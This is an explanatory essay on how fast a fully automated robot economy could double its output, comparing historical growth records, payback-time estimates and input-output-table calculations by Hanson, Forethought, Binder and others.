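# The robot economy and its doubling time: estimating how fast automated production could grow, and what that means for jobs and wealth

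## What a doubling time measures and where the idea comes from

In a robot economy, machines do the work of production, including building more machines. Economists and AI researchers usually express how fast such an economy could grow as a doubling time, the time a quantity takes to become twice as large. World output now doubles every twenty to thirty years. Several recent estimates for a fully automated economy are close to one year. At that rate, production would grow about a thousandfold in ten years, so the difference matters for what people could earn from work and who would own most wealth.

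### From growth rates to doubling times

Anything that grows at a constant rate doubles at regular intervals. If growth compounds continuously at a rate g per year, the doubling time in years is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.693) divided by g. A rate of 0.03 gives a doubling time of about 23 years, and a rate of 0.69 gives about one year.

Statistical offices usually quote growth from one year to the next, and for a yearly rate r the doubling time is 0.693 divided by the natural logarithm of 1 + r. At 3%, continuous and yearly rates both give a doubling time of about 23 years, but at high rates the results differ. A quantity doubles in 2.3 years at a continuous rate of 0.30 and in 2.6 years at a yearly rate of 30%. A continuous rate of 0.69 equals yearly growth of 100%, and a reader who mistakes it for yearly growth of 69% will get a doubling time of 1.3 years instead of one.

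Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, set the threshold for "explosive growth" at 30% because that is ten times the average rate since 1900. He illustrates the pace with electrification, which took Britain and the United States from 1880 to 1950. At ten times the speed, it would have taken seven years.

### Why more machines do not double output today

Production uses labor (the work people do) and capital (lasting things such as machines, buildings and power plants). Capital can make consumer goods or more capital. The share of output that goes into new capital is the savings rate, and the share of existing capital that wears out or goes out of service each year is depreciation. The yearly growth rate of capital is the savings rate times the yearly return on capital, minus depreciation.

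In *Is a singularity just around the corner* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson estimated that the world of 1995 had a savings rate of 56%, a return of 15% and depreciation of 5%, which gives growth of 3.4% a year. His savings rate looks high because he counts skills and research as capital, and he admits that one assumption behind these estimates is somewhat arbitrary. If the return rose to 75% and people reinvested everything, capital would grow at a continuous rate of 70% a year and double in about twelve months. Depreciation matters less at that speed, though it varies with the kind of capital. *The AI industrial explosion part 1* (2026), by the researcher Damon Binder, puts it at 10–20% a year for equipment and 2–4% for structures.

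Today nobody can reach such returns just by adding machines, because machines need people to use them. Davidson gives the example of laptops. A billion excellent laptops, given to the workers who would benefit most, would raise world output, and a second billion would raise it somewhat further. After ten billion, another billion would add very little, because nobody would be left to use them.

Hanson points out in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries. That leaves about one-third for capital. In the simplest standard model of production, this one-third is also the exponent on capital in the formula for output, so doubling the machines while the workforce stays the same multiplies output by the cube root of 2, a gain of 26%. Another 26% gain requires adding twice as many machines. If machines could also do the labor,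 doubling them would double both inputs, and output would double too. Returns would no longer diminish, at least until land or raw materials ran short.

### Robots, physical output and GDP

A claim that "the economy doubles in a year" may refer to the number of robots, the quantity of physical goods produced, or gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of everything produced for final use. These can grow at very different rates.

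Robots are the easiest to count. Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) defines the robot doubling time as the time needed to double the world's robots and other physical actuators (machines that move or shape things). The most recent doubling took six years, while world GDP takes more than twenty years to double. Robots can therefore multiply quickly for a long time without changing total output much, as long as they remain a small part of production. Forethought describes a whole set of factories reproducing, with machines making parts for the machines that make other machines, rather than a single robot copying itself.

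Physical output of every kind, such as tonnes of steel or kilowatt-hours of electricity per year, can double only when the whole production chain has doubled, including mines and power plants. Physical output is the quantity to track when judging how fast an automated economy could expand. The number of robots can substitute for this measure only if everything the robots depend on grows at the same rate.

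GDP weights each product by its value. Davidson explains that it can double because people make twice as many things, or because they make the same number of things and each is worth twice as much. A better phone adds to GDP without any extra tonnage. For robots, the reverse case matters more, where physical output grows much faster than GDP. Manufacturing accounted for less than 10% of American GDP when Hanson wrote for IEEE Spectrum, so doubling factory output at unchanged prices would have raised GDP by less than a tenth. But prices would change, and if they collapsed, GDP would be even harder to interpret.

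The time a robot takes to pay for itself can also be confused with the doubling time. A robot might earn back its purchase price in six months, but that price covers only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. Doubling the number of robots also requires building another factory. Carl Shulman, a researcher whose interviews did much to spread the idea of a robot doubling time, discussed this on the Dwarkesh Podcast in June 2023. He used a machine's payback time as a first step towards estimating the physical replication time, and warned that the two would diverge.

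### Doubling times in the past

The longest record of doubling times for output comes from Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), which models estimated world output over the past two million years as a small number of eras, each growing at its own steady rate. Earlier work had mostly followed population, and David Roodman, writing for Open Philanthropy, credits Hanson as the first to study economic output over such a span.

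| Era | Doubling time | Equivalent yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging, from about 2 million BC | 224,000–230,000 years | 0.0003% |
| Farming, from about 4800 BC | 860–909 years | 0.08% |
| Industry, in the twentieth century | about 15 years | 4.7% |

The ranges come from two ways of joining the eras. Hanson first added the exponential curves, then tried a formula that lets one era blend into the next. In the blended version, industry has an underlying doubling time of 6.3 years, which is faster than the world economy has ever grown. Hanson attributes this to the transition to industry still being under way.

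The oldest figures deserve little weight. The economic historian Brad De Long inferred ancient output from population, reasoning that people long lived near subsistence, so output rose and fell with their numbers. Hanson's series has only two population estimates for the time before 10,000 BC, both from later research than De Long's. Hanson concedes in *Testing My Growth Model* that the data on foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor".

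Hanson's modern doubling time of 15 years matches the fastest stretch of the twentieth century but overstates the pace since. In *Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post that lists successive doublings of world output, one doubling took the 40 years to 1940, and the next three took 20 years to 1960, 15 to 1975 and 20 to 1995. The one after that took longer than 20 years. Davidson's average of 3% a year, or a doubling every 20 to 30 years, is the better baseline for today.

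Hanson also projected the pattern forward, assuming that the next era would be faster than industry by a factor like those of earlier transitions. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a short announcement of his results, gave a doubling time between one month and four years. He later got one to two and a half weeks with the blended formula, which he prefers. Estimates ranging from a week to four years call for caution, and so does a test Hanson ran on the only forecast that could be checked. With data only up to 1900, the simple sum of curves implied 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold growth in his series. The blended formula, which gave the shortest doubling times, implied 22-fold growth.

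Other researchers doubt that there were distinct eras. They think growth sped up more or less continuously, as larger populations produced more ideas and more ideas supported larger populations, until falling birth rates ended this feedback in the late nineteenth century. Roodman built a statistical model of this kind and fitted it to 12,000 years of data. It implied explosive growth within a few decades. The evidence can hardly settle the matter. In the online debate *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, a researcher who built one of the competing models wrote that the data are so bad that elaborate mathematics may give no more insight than verbal argument.

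Growth has sped up by large factors before, so the historical record is evidence against treating 3% growth as a law of nature. But we can't get the doubling time of a robot economy from that record, and have to work it out from how machines make machines.

### From von Neumann to the robot doubling time

The mathematician John von Neumann worked on both halves of this problem, in separate projects. In 1932 he read a paper at Princeton that appeared in English as *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945). It describes an economy whose goods go into making one another. Each production process uses up certain amounts of some goods and yields amounts of others, and the economy can expand by a factor α per period only if, for every good,

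output of the good ≥ α × amount of the good used up.

An economy as a whole can grow only as fast as the good with the lowest ratio of output to use. Suppose a year's production uses up 100 tonnes of steel and 10 machine tools, and yields 180 tonnes and 15 machine tools. Steel could grow by 80%, but the economy as a whole can grow by only 50% unless producers shift effort from steel to machine tools. Von Neumann proved that the available production processes determine a single expansion factor for the whole economy.

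He had to assume that all income beyond the necessities of life goes back into production, and that labor "can be expanded in unlimited quantities". The labor assumption is false for human workers but nearly true for robots and computers, which can be produced from inputs like any other good. Later researchers took up his mathematics for this reason.

Von Neumann's other project concerned machines that copy themselves. In lectures in 1948 and 1949, according to the history *From Idea to Reality*, he designed a machine with three units: one builds whatever a coded tape describes, one copies the tape, and one controls the other two. Given a tape describing itself, the machine builds a duplicate and gives it a copy of the tape. It can also build other things, so it is a general-purpose factory. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the physical version he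 imagined, a machine in a stockroom of spare parts. This leaves out most of the economic problem, because somebody has to make the parts, and the design also omitted energy and maintenance. A 1982 NASA conference paper, *Replicating systems concepts*, came closer to a real industry by proposing a lunar factory that could mine, manufacture and build duplicates of itself.

Hanson brought the subject into growth economics, and he began as a sceptic. In his June 1998 essay he argued that a single technology could bring very fast growth only if it improved almost every kind of investment at once, because whatever it failed to improve would become the bottleneck. Machine labor is the obvious candidate, since nearly all production needs labor. By September he had drafted a model of it, the paper now usually cited as *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). Once machines can replace workers,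 steady growth in this model is

g = (a + m × c) / (1 − k − m),

where a is the yearly improvement in general technology (1%), c the rate at which computers get cheaper (0.35, a halving every two years), m the weight of labor and computers in production (0.27) and k the weight of other capital (0.5). The result is 45% a year, a doubling every 18 months, compared with 4.3% and 16 years before the change. The number of machine workers grows faster still, at about 80% a year, because each one keeps getting cheaper. It doubles roughly every ten months, a clear case of workers and output doubling at different speeds.

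Binder cites this paper among estimates that agree with his own, but the agreement supports his estimate less than it appears to. All the acceleration in Hanson's example comes from computers getting cheaper. If c is set to zero in Hanson's formula, so that their price stops falling, growth after automation falls to 4.3%. Binder instead holds technology fixed and asks how fast existing kinds of machines could reproduce. Hanson meant his assumptions to be conservative, and he included diminishing returns even when all inputs grow together. But he also ignored depreciation and construction time, which makes growth look faster.

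In a 2021 report, Davidson extended the question from one model to many. He found that standard growth models often produce explosive growth once AI can replace human workers, and he put the probability of such growth this century at 10% or more. Shulman then put the question in physical terms, asking how long a set of computers, robots, factories and supporting equipment would need to produce an equal set. He discussed this again, along with objections about the speed of doubling, in a 2024 interview with Wiblin and Harris, *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*. Forethought's 2025 note used the robot doubling time as its central measure and tentatively estimated that the first doubling would take around a year. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) used American industrial statistics to reach a similar figure for the doubling time of output.

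All of the recent estimates of a doubling time near one year assume full automation, meaning that machines can do every task production needs, including making more machines. Binder argues that economists who forecast only a few extra percentage points of growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and that this is a claim about technology, not economics. That goes a little too far. Davidson, who takes explosive growth seriously, lists ways it could fail even with very capable AI, including slow extraction of raw materials and a deliberate choice to grow more slowly. Still, the estimates depend mostly on full automation. The next steps assume it to find out what physical production would allow, and later steps test whether it is likely to hold.

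## A first estimate from payback times

The quickest way to estimate how fast an automated economy could grow is to compare the cost of its equipment with the value of what that equipment produces in a year. A machine shop that cost $2 million and produces $1 million of new machinery a year has a payback time of two years. Such figures are easy to find for factories and robots, but converting them into a doubling time requires a growth model and attention to the costs they leave out.

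### Growth when output is proportional to capital

Suppose each dollar of capital produces A dollars of output a year, however much capital there is. The yearly return on capital is then A, so with a savings rate s and depreciation d, capital grows at the rate

g = s × A − d.

In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023, revised 2025), a review of growth models, the economists Trammell and Korinek describe A as the number of machines a machine can build per year. If A is 0.5, depreciation is 10% a year and people reinvest everything, capital grows at a continuous rate of 40% a year and doubles in 1.7 years. If people consume half the output, growth drops to 15% and doubling takes 4.6 years, because investment halves while depreciation stays at 10%.

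Full automation makes this proportionality plausible, because a second set of mines, power plants, factories, robots and computers should then produce as much as the first.

That is only approximately true. Nobody can double the supply of land and ore deposits, though Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5%. If natural resources have a weight of 5% in the usual formula for output, doubling everything else raises output by 93% instead of 100%. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* suggests an error in the other direction, because a larger economy also innovates more, so doubling all its inputs can more than double its output. Proportionality seems a fair assumption for a few doublings with fixed technology.

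It also doesn't require robots to cut hair or teach children. Trammell and Korinek show that the formula for the growth of capital holds even if machines can replace workers only in making capital goods. Consumption may then grow more slowly than capital, because it still depends on human labor.

A payback time P fits into this model as A = 1/P. If people reinvest all output continuously and nothing wears out, the doubling time is 0.69 × P. It is shorter than P because the first new machines start producing before the rest are ready. If all the new machines started work together at the end, the doubling time would be P itself. With continuous reinvestment and depreciation, it is

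0.69 × P / (1 − d × P).

Depreciation hardly matters when the payback time is a few months, but it can cancel all the gains from compounding when the payback time is two years or more.

### What American factories produce

Forethought applies this reasoning to American manufacturing, which in 2022 used about $5.4 trillion of physical capital to produce $2.6 trillion of value added (the value of its output minus the materials and services it bought). Dividing capital by value added gives about 2.1 years. Forethought's note misprints both amounts as billions, and its summary table inverts the ratio. FRED's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026), a series in the Federal Reserve's public database, confirms that the scale is trillions, with manufacturing value added at an annual rate of $2.95 trillion in the third quarter of 2025.

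Forethought treats the 2.1 years as a doubling time. Continuous reinvestment would shorten it to 1.4 years, but depreciation would lengthen it. In *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, Poleg calculates from official accounts that business equipment lost 13.7% of its value to depreciation in 2024, and structures lost 2.8%. With both effects included, manufacturing capital would double in 1.7 years if it were half equipment and half structures, and in 2.0 years if it were all equipment. About two years is therefore a reasonable starting estimate, because the two effects Forethought leaves out roughly offset each other.

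The $5.4 trillion does not include robots to replace the workers. Forethought thinks labor makes up very roughly half the cost of producing capital goods, or $1.3 trillion a year here. If each robot costs $100,000 and does $240,000 of work a year, the figures Forethought uses elsewhere, about 5.4 million robots could replace that labor. They would cost $540 billion, adding a tenth to the capital stock. Forethought expects that running factories day and night would more than make up for the extra capital. That seems likely for plants that now close in the evening, but steelworks and chip factories already run around the clock.

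The estimate falls from about two years to one only because Forethought also assumes that AI management would make the equipment two to four times as productive. It bases this on how far the best workers and firms outperform average ones, which would suggest a sixfold gain, and then scales the gain down because new factories are hard to build quickly. This is the weakest step. The estimate depends on output per dollar of machinery, and one worker producing twice as much as another doesn't show that the machinery could produce more. A lathe, for example, may already be cutting as fast as its tools allow.

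Manufacturing also depends on capital in other industries, such as mines, power stations and railways. The Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026) value all US fixed assets at $91.5 trillion at the end of 2024, about 3.2 times that year's GDP of $29 trillion. With depreciation of about 5%, that ratio gives a doubling time of 2.6 years. But the total includes houses and government property, most of which an economy focused on building machines would not need to copy. Private business capital alone was $35.9 trillion, according to FRED's *Current-Cost Net Stock of Fixed Assets* (2025). Dividing that by GDP gives a payback time of only 1.2 years, which is too short because houses and public assets help to produce part of GDP. National totals can't narrow the range much further.

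### How soon a robot repays its cost

Forethought's other estimate starts from a single humanoid robot. An American manual laborer earns about $40,000 a year. Forethought supposes that a robot could work three times as many hours and get twice as much done per hour, because AI would direct it as well as the most productive people direct themselves. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year. Humanoid robots now cost roughly $30,000 to $150,000 to make, and one that cost $100,000 would pay for itself in five months.

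Forethought then lengthens this considerably to pay for new factories. If a factory's cost is now spread over ten years of production, but the number of robots has to double in one year, the builders need ten times as much factory per robot. For a doubling time of T years, the multiplier is 10/T. Robots can pay for their own doubling when

$240,000 × T = $100,000 × (1 − f + f × 10/T),

where f is the part of the robot's price that covers factory buildings and equipment. If f is a quarter, T is 1.2 years. If f is the whole price, T is 2.0 years. Forethought doesn't write out this equation, but its own range after the correction is one to two years.

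Building faster also costs more. A new factory usually takes one or two years to build, and doubling the robots in five months would mean building factories in weeks. Forethought expects the extra cost to be very large at that speed, if it is possible at all, and small when doubling takes two years. If half the cost of making a robot is human mental work, it then argues, cheap AI could halve the doubling time to about a year or less. So this estimate, like the one from manufacturing, gets down to a year only by assuming a benefit from AI. Forethought puts less weight on the robot calculation, and its conclusion is more cautious than its headline figure, with initial doubling times "on the order of a few years".

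Binder gets a much shorter payback of six weeks for a $30,000 robot that replaces labor at $30 an hour. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a robot working all 8,760 hours of the year replaces roughly $260,000 of labor at that wage. That is close to Forethought's $240,000, so nearly all of the difference in payback comes from the price of the robot. Binder's price is a forecast for mass production, based on the similarity between the parts of a humanoid robot and those of a car. Binder says today's robots cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars because companies make few of them and do a lot of custom engineering.

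The six weeks cover only the robot's body. Binder assumes that a human brain has about one petaflop of computing power (a million billion calculations per second), a central estimate from a 2020 report by Joseph Carlsmith. A 30-petaflop server costs about $425,000, including its share of the data center. A robot working nonstop would need a thirtieth of the server's capacity, or about $14,000 of computing equipment.

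| Estimate | Capital per robot | Work per year | Payback time | Doubling time if robots could copy themselves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, before corrections | $100,000 | $240,000 | 5 months | 3.5 months |
| Binder, body only | $30,000 | $260,000 | 6 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Binder, with computing added | $44,000 | $260,000 | 9 weeks | 6 weeks |

The estimate of the brain's computing power is uncertain by four orders of magnitude. If a robot needed a hundred petaflops, its computing equipment would cost $1.4 million and the payback time would be more than five years. Forethought avoids this problem by assuming an unlimited supply of AI. For desk work, one server could replace over a hundred people who work office hours, and Binder estimates a payback time of about a week. At $30 an hour, it comes to nearly three weeks.

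### Why the economy doubles more slowly than a robot pays for itself

Payback times this short would attract investors. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates a return of 200% a year, even after allowing $25,000 a year for a robot's electricity, computing, maintenance and other wear. It argues that with outside investment, the number of robots could grow even faster than their own earnings would allow, until the market was saturated. This is plausible while robots are a small industry that can buy steel, motors and factory space from a much larger economy, but the economy as a whole has to produce all of these itself.

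In the manufacturing figures, robots would make up only about a tenth of the capital in an automated factory sector. Even if they could copy themselves in weeks, the other nine-tenths would still take about two years to reproduce. The price of robots should therefore have a limited effect on the doubling time. In Binder's economy-wide calculation, making robots and computing ten times as expensive makes a robot's payback time ten times as long, but lengthens the doubling time only from 1.2 to 2.1 years.

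Wages cause a different error. Employers pay $30 an hour because workers are scarce. Once robots are plentiful, competition will push down the price of their work, and with it what people can earn for the same tasks. If the price fell to $3.42 an hour, a $30,000 robot would take a year to pay for itself instead of six weeks, even though it would still assemble as many parts per hour. The payback time in dollars therefore mainly measures how profitable the first robots would be, rather than how fast robots could physically reproduce. Falling prices distort the manufacturing ratio less, because machinery counts on both sides of it, as capital and as output, which is a good reason to prefer that ratio, as Forethought does.

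### Comparison with growth models

The 18-month doubling time in Hanson's 2001 paper falls within the range of these estimates, but it depends on falling computer prices and is very sensitive to his other assumptions. If he raises the weights of labor and capital in production by a fifth, while slowing general technology to keep growth before automation about the same, the doubling time after automation drops below six months. If a small set of jobs with a weight of 5% in production stays exclusively human, the doubling time rises to 27 months. Because the result varies this much, it is only weak support for a figure of one year.

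Trammell and Korinek don't commit to a rate for A, but they do calculate that when land is fixed, long-run growth settles at the yearly rate of technological improvement divided by land's share of income. With a land share of 5%, the economy grows twenty times as fast as technology improves, compared with one and a half times as fast when labor is the fixed factor and capital's share is a third. If technology improves by 1% a year, an economy with that 5% land share would grow by 20% a year and double every three and a half years.

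That looks slower than the manufacturing estimate because it describes a much later stage. With the manufacturing ratio, about 8% depreciation and everything reinvested, capital would at first grow at about 40% a year. Land would slow it very gradually. Even with no improvement in technology, capital would have to multiply roughly 50,000-fold before growth fell to 20%. The first few doublings depend far less on land than on how much capital it takes to make more capital. Measuring that requires tracking what each industry buys from all the others.

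## A full estimate from input-output tables

A payback time covers a single machine or factory, but a factory needs steel, a steelworks needs ore and electricity, and a power station needs more steel and machinery. To account for all these links together, the economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output tables in the 1930s, which list what each industry buys from every other industry. In 1945, as Binder recounts, Leontief used them to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used the method to study how fast industry could remobilize for a war with the Soviet Union.

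In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, Binder uses American input-output tables to estimate how fast all industries could expand together if producers reinvested everything, a question von Neumann raised in 1932. This maximum growth rate is also called the Von Neumann growth rate. Binder assumes that machines do all the work and that production methods otherwise stay the same. If machine labor costs nothing, the maximum growth rate is 0.61 a year, a doubling time of 1.1 years.

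### The balance between output and its uses

The calculation needs three sets of numbers for each industry, all per dollar of yearly output:

- A: the goods the industry uses up in production, such as the steel in a car.
- B: the capital goods it must have in place, such as the presses and buildings of a car factory.
- D: the capital goods it must replace each year because they wear out.

A and D are yearly flows, while B is a stock. If an industry needs $2 of equipment for every $1 of yearly output, its entries in B add up to 2.

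With consumption and foreign trade set to zero, each good has only three uses:

output = inputs used up + replacement + new capital.

If every industry grows at the same rate g, new capital each year is g times existing capital. Let v be the list of all industries' outputs. Then

v = A v + D v + g B v.

This is an eigenvalue problem. For tables of this kind, the Perron–Frobenius theorem guarantees a single growth rate at which no industry has to produce a negative amount. That rate is the maximum growth rate, and v gives the mix of industries that can sustain it. Binder gives each industry one fixed recipe, which makes the problem much easier to solve than von Neumann's version, where producers can choose among several processes for each good.

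To solve it on a computer, rewrite the balance as

(I − A − D)⁻¹ B v = (1/g) v,

where I is the identity matrix. The left side is the output that producers would need, counting all their suppliers, to build a second set of the capital behind v. Start with any mix of industries, multiply it by the matrix (I − A − D)⁻¹ B, scale the result back to its original size, and repeat until the mix stops changing. Each multiplication then enlarges the mix by a factor of 1/g.

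### An example with two industries

A simple example is an economy that produces only machines and materials. All machine output becomes capital. Producing one unit of machines takes 0.4 units of materials, and producing one unit of materials uses up 0.2 units of materials. To produce one unit a year, the machine industry must have 0.8 units of machines in place, and the materials industry must have 1.2. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

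Suppose the machine industry produces 100 units a year. It uses 40 units of materials, so the materials industry has to produce 50, because it uses up 10 itself. The machine industry then needs 80 machines in place and the materials industry 60, a total of 140. Of the 100 new machines, 14 replace worn-out ones and 86 add to the stock. The stock grows by 86/140 a year, or

g = 1/1.4 − 0.1 = 0.61,

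and doubles in 1.1 years. The 1.4 is the number of machines, in both industries together, that the economy needs for each machine it produces per year.

Counting only the machine industry's own machines gives a growth rate of 1/0.8 − 0.1 = 1.15 a year, a doubling time of seven months. Including the suppliers' machines cuts that rate almost in half, to 0.61. Replacing workers with robots would lower it further. If this took another 0.14 machines for each machine produced per year, the total requirement would rise from 1.4 to 1.54 and growth would fall to 0.55.

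### The American data

The Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis needs several more years to assemble the detailed tables, so the newest ones cover 2017. They list 402 industries. Binder keeps the 398 whose codes also appear as product codes, and divides each industry's purchases by its output to get A.

The capital data are coarser. Official statistics give the value of equipment and structures for only about 70 broad industries, so Binder assigns each detailed industry the capital-to-output ratio of its broad industry. He then uses a breakdown into about 60 types of asset, such as trucks and metalworking machinery, to identify which industries would have to produce that capital. He adds $7.1 trillion of public roads, water systems and electric utilities, which raises total capital from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. Equipment and structures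 have separate depreciation rates, so capital wears out at around 3% a year in electricity supply and more than 15% in electronics manufacturing.

Surveys of plant capacity show how much more the same equipment could produce. If a plant could make 30% more, Binder divides the plant's capital requirement per unit of output by 1.3. The materials requirement stays the same, because a tonne of steel takes the same amount of ore however many hours the mill runs.

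To replace the workers, Binder adds a robot industry and a computing industry. One $30,000 robot body does the physical work of about four people who each earn $70,000 a year, so an industry needs about ten cents' worth of robots for every dollar it now spends on physical labor in a year. A $425,000 server replaces about 130 workers, which adds about five cents' worth of computing equipment for every dollar of annual wages, for both physical and office work. Binder assumes that robot makers buy the same inputs as a blend of machinery, electronics, car and electrical equipment makers, and that their factories resemble car factories. Each robot also needs about one kilowatt of electricity, and each server needs about 12.

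### Growth rates with and without the cost of robots

This table gives growth per year, with doubling times in brackets.

| How plants operate | Free labor | Robots and computing at central cost | At ten times that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| As they do now | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.33 (2.1 years) |
| Present shifts, no idle machines | 0.77 (0.90 years) | 0.72 (0.97 years) | 0.42 (1.7 years) |
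| Around the clock, with normal downtime | 0.85 (0.82 years) | 0.79 (0.88 years) | 0.46 (1.5 years) |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 (0.50 years) | 1.26 (0.55 years) | 0.69 (1.0 years) |

Today's economy grows far more slowly with the same production methods. According to Binder, people consume about four-fifths of output, and most of the rest goes to replacing worn-out capital.

Operating hours affect the result more than the price of robots, at least near the central estimate. The bottom row is a theoretical limit, since cutting tools wear out and equipment needs to cool. Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the bottom two rows. The outcome depends a good deal on industries that now stop at night. Construction works about 40 hours a week and mining 46, while utilities already run about 140. Binder assumes that a machine wears out at the same yearly rate however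 long it runs each day. If wear rose in proportion to output, growth with free labor would be 2.5 percentage points lower in the third row and about nine points lower in the fourth. Neither reduction changes the doubling time much.

The cost of robots and computing affects growth more than Binder's essay for general readers suggests. He writes in the essay that even a tenfold increase in this cost would not affect growth significantly, but in his table it reduces growth from 0.56 to 0.33, a drop of about two-fifths.

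### The mix of industries

The maximum growth rate applies only to an economy with the right mix of industries, and today's mix is very different.

| Industry | Share of output now | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
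| Robots | – | 1.4% |
| Data centers | – | 0.5% |

The six existing industries in the table together grow from about a tenth of output to more than three-fifths. These shares use current prices, which would change as the economy shifted, so *The AI industrial explosion part 1* warns against reading them too literally. Machinery's sixteenfold increase is still large enough to show a clear shift toward that industry.

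The growing economy leaves out most consumer goods and services because factories don't use them, so its growth rate depends mainly on whether machines can do construction, machining and assembly. This doubling time is shorter than the estimate of about two years based on manufacturing's capital and value added, partly because construction makes up a fifth of the growing economy and builders own relatively little equipment for the amount they produce.

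### Dollars as a measure of physical quantities

The tables are in dollars, although the question is about tonnes and kilowatt-hours. A uniform change in a good's price doesn't affect the result, as the two-industry example shows. If the price of materials doubles, the machine industry spends 0.8 on materials per unit of output instead of 0.4. The materials industry needs 0.6 units of machines per dollar of output instead of 1.2, because each dollar represents half as much material. Producing 100 units of machines now takes materials output worth 100. The machine industry needs 80 units of machines and the materials industry needs 60, the same total of 140 as before. *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*, also by Binder, generalizes this argument to the full tables.

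The input-output estimate assumes that all buyers pay the same price for the same thing. Aluminum smelters usually pay less for a kilowatt-hour than offices do, so a dollar of their spending buys more electricity. Using an average price therefore understates how much power heavy industry needs, and heavy industry dominates the growing economy. This makes growth look faster than it would be, though the error is probably modest because part of the discount reflects lower delivery costs.

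### Average plants and old tables

Each recipe is an average of all the plants in an industry. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more output from the same inputs than the average plant, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data in *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3*. An automated economy could copy the better plants, but Binder thinks AI could close only about a third of the gap, because the rest comes from pricing, location and measurement error. Using average recipes therefore makes the estimate somewhat too low.

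Combining different industries also tends to lower the estimate. When *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* uses 71 industries instead of 398, its estimate falls from 0.61 to 0.57 a year with free labor, and from 0.56 to 0.53 once robots and computing are included. Binder attributes such differences to mixing industries that need a lot of capital with others that need little.

The age of the tables has the opposite effect. When Binder repeated the free-labor calculation with tables going back to 1947, he found that the maximum growth rate had more than halved over seventy years, a decline of at least 1% a year. Manufacturers had replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also the capital needed for each unit of output. If the decline has continued since 2017, tables for 2026 would give a maximum growth rate of about 0.56 instead of 0.61. This would lengthen the doubling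 time by about a month, so the age of the data isn't a serious problem.

### How much computing a worker needs

The assumed computing need is much more uncertain. Binder gets 130 workers per server by taking Carlsmith's estimate of one petaflop per brain and adjusting for working hours, since a server can run for all 8,760 hours in a year and a person works only about 2,000.

We can extend the table's results to other costs because 1/g rises by roughly 0.14 for each multiple of the central cost of robots and computing. With plants operating as they do now, 1/g is 1.64 if labor is free, 1.79 at the central cost, and 3.03 at ten times that cost. If both robots and computing cost a hundred times the central estimate, 1/g would be about 16, so growth would be about 6% a year and the economy would take eleven years to double.

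Carlsmith's range allows for computing needs a hundred times higher than assumed here. Replacing a worker who earns $70,000 a year would then take about $330,000 of computing equipment. At that price, employers would keep people in many jobs, and AI would not meet the usual definition of AGI, which requires a competitive cost. In a forum reply under the username djbinder, Binder accepts that computing costs a thousand times higher would greatly slow growth, but he expects such costs to fall quickly. The estimate of about a year therefore assumes that machine labor is cheap as well as capable.

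### Other countries and independent checks

*The AI industrial explosion part 1* repeats the free-labor calculation for 18 OECD countries, using 2018 tables with 45 industries. Germany has the lowest growth rate, 0.39 a year, or a doubling time of 1.8 years. Japan's rate is 0.50 and France's is 0.68. The average, excluding Ireland and the United Kingdom, is 0.54, or a doubling time of 1.3 years. Ireland's rate of 1.14 is misleading because multinational companies book profits there on production elsewhere, and Binder attributes the United Kingdom's rate of 0.92 to poor capital data.

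The United States also comes out at 0.54 in this comparison, so American recipes are not unusually favorable. But all 18 results use the same method and assume free labor, so the comparison is a check on the American data and little else. It also leaves out China, which has the most manufacturing of any country but is not an OECD member. Binder suspects that developing countries, whose industries use more labor and less capital, could grow faster, but he found no tables detailed enough to check.

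Checks by other methods, such as Forethought's payback estimates, are much rougher. An engineer commenting on *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* had separately estimated that a machine shop with human workers could copy its own equipment in about a year. The agreement is encouraging, but a machine shop buys its metal and electricity from outside, so its task is easier than a whole economy's. A replication with the same tables would be more valuable, especially because Binder wrote the technical appendices with heavy AI assistance and had to recalibrate the robot and computing industries in May 2026. The recalibration lowered the growth rates moderately.

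A broader criticism is that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. It was made by the person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum. The criticism is fair, because the calculation assumes full automation and doesn't estimate its probability.

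### Whether advanced chips would limit growth first

The most specific objection is that advanced computer chips, which every robot and AI worker would need, could be the bottleneck. In his forum reply, djbinder argues that chips make up too little of the economy's physical capital for this, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that a larger chip industry could compensate for long lead times. But he says he has not studied this in detail and that the problem could be "hidden within a larger sector".

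There is good reason to suspect that it is. Semiconductors have their own recipe in the 398-industry table, but their capital-to-output ratio comes from electronics manufacturing as a whole, which includes much simpler assembly work. The calculation also treats the United States as a closed economy, so it uses American recipes for imported chips and for the Dutch machines that print their circuits. A small share of capital doesn't settle the question either, because in von Neumann's model an essential good can hold back the whole economy however little producers spend on it.

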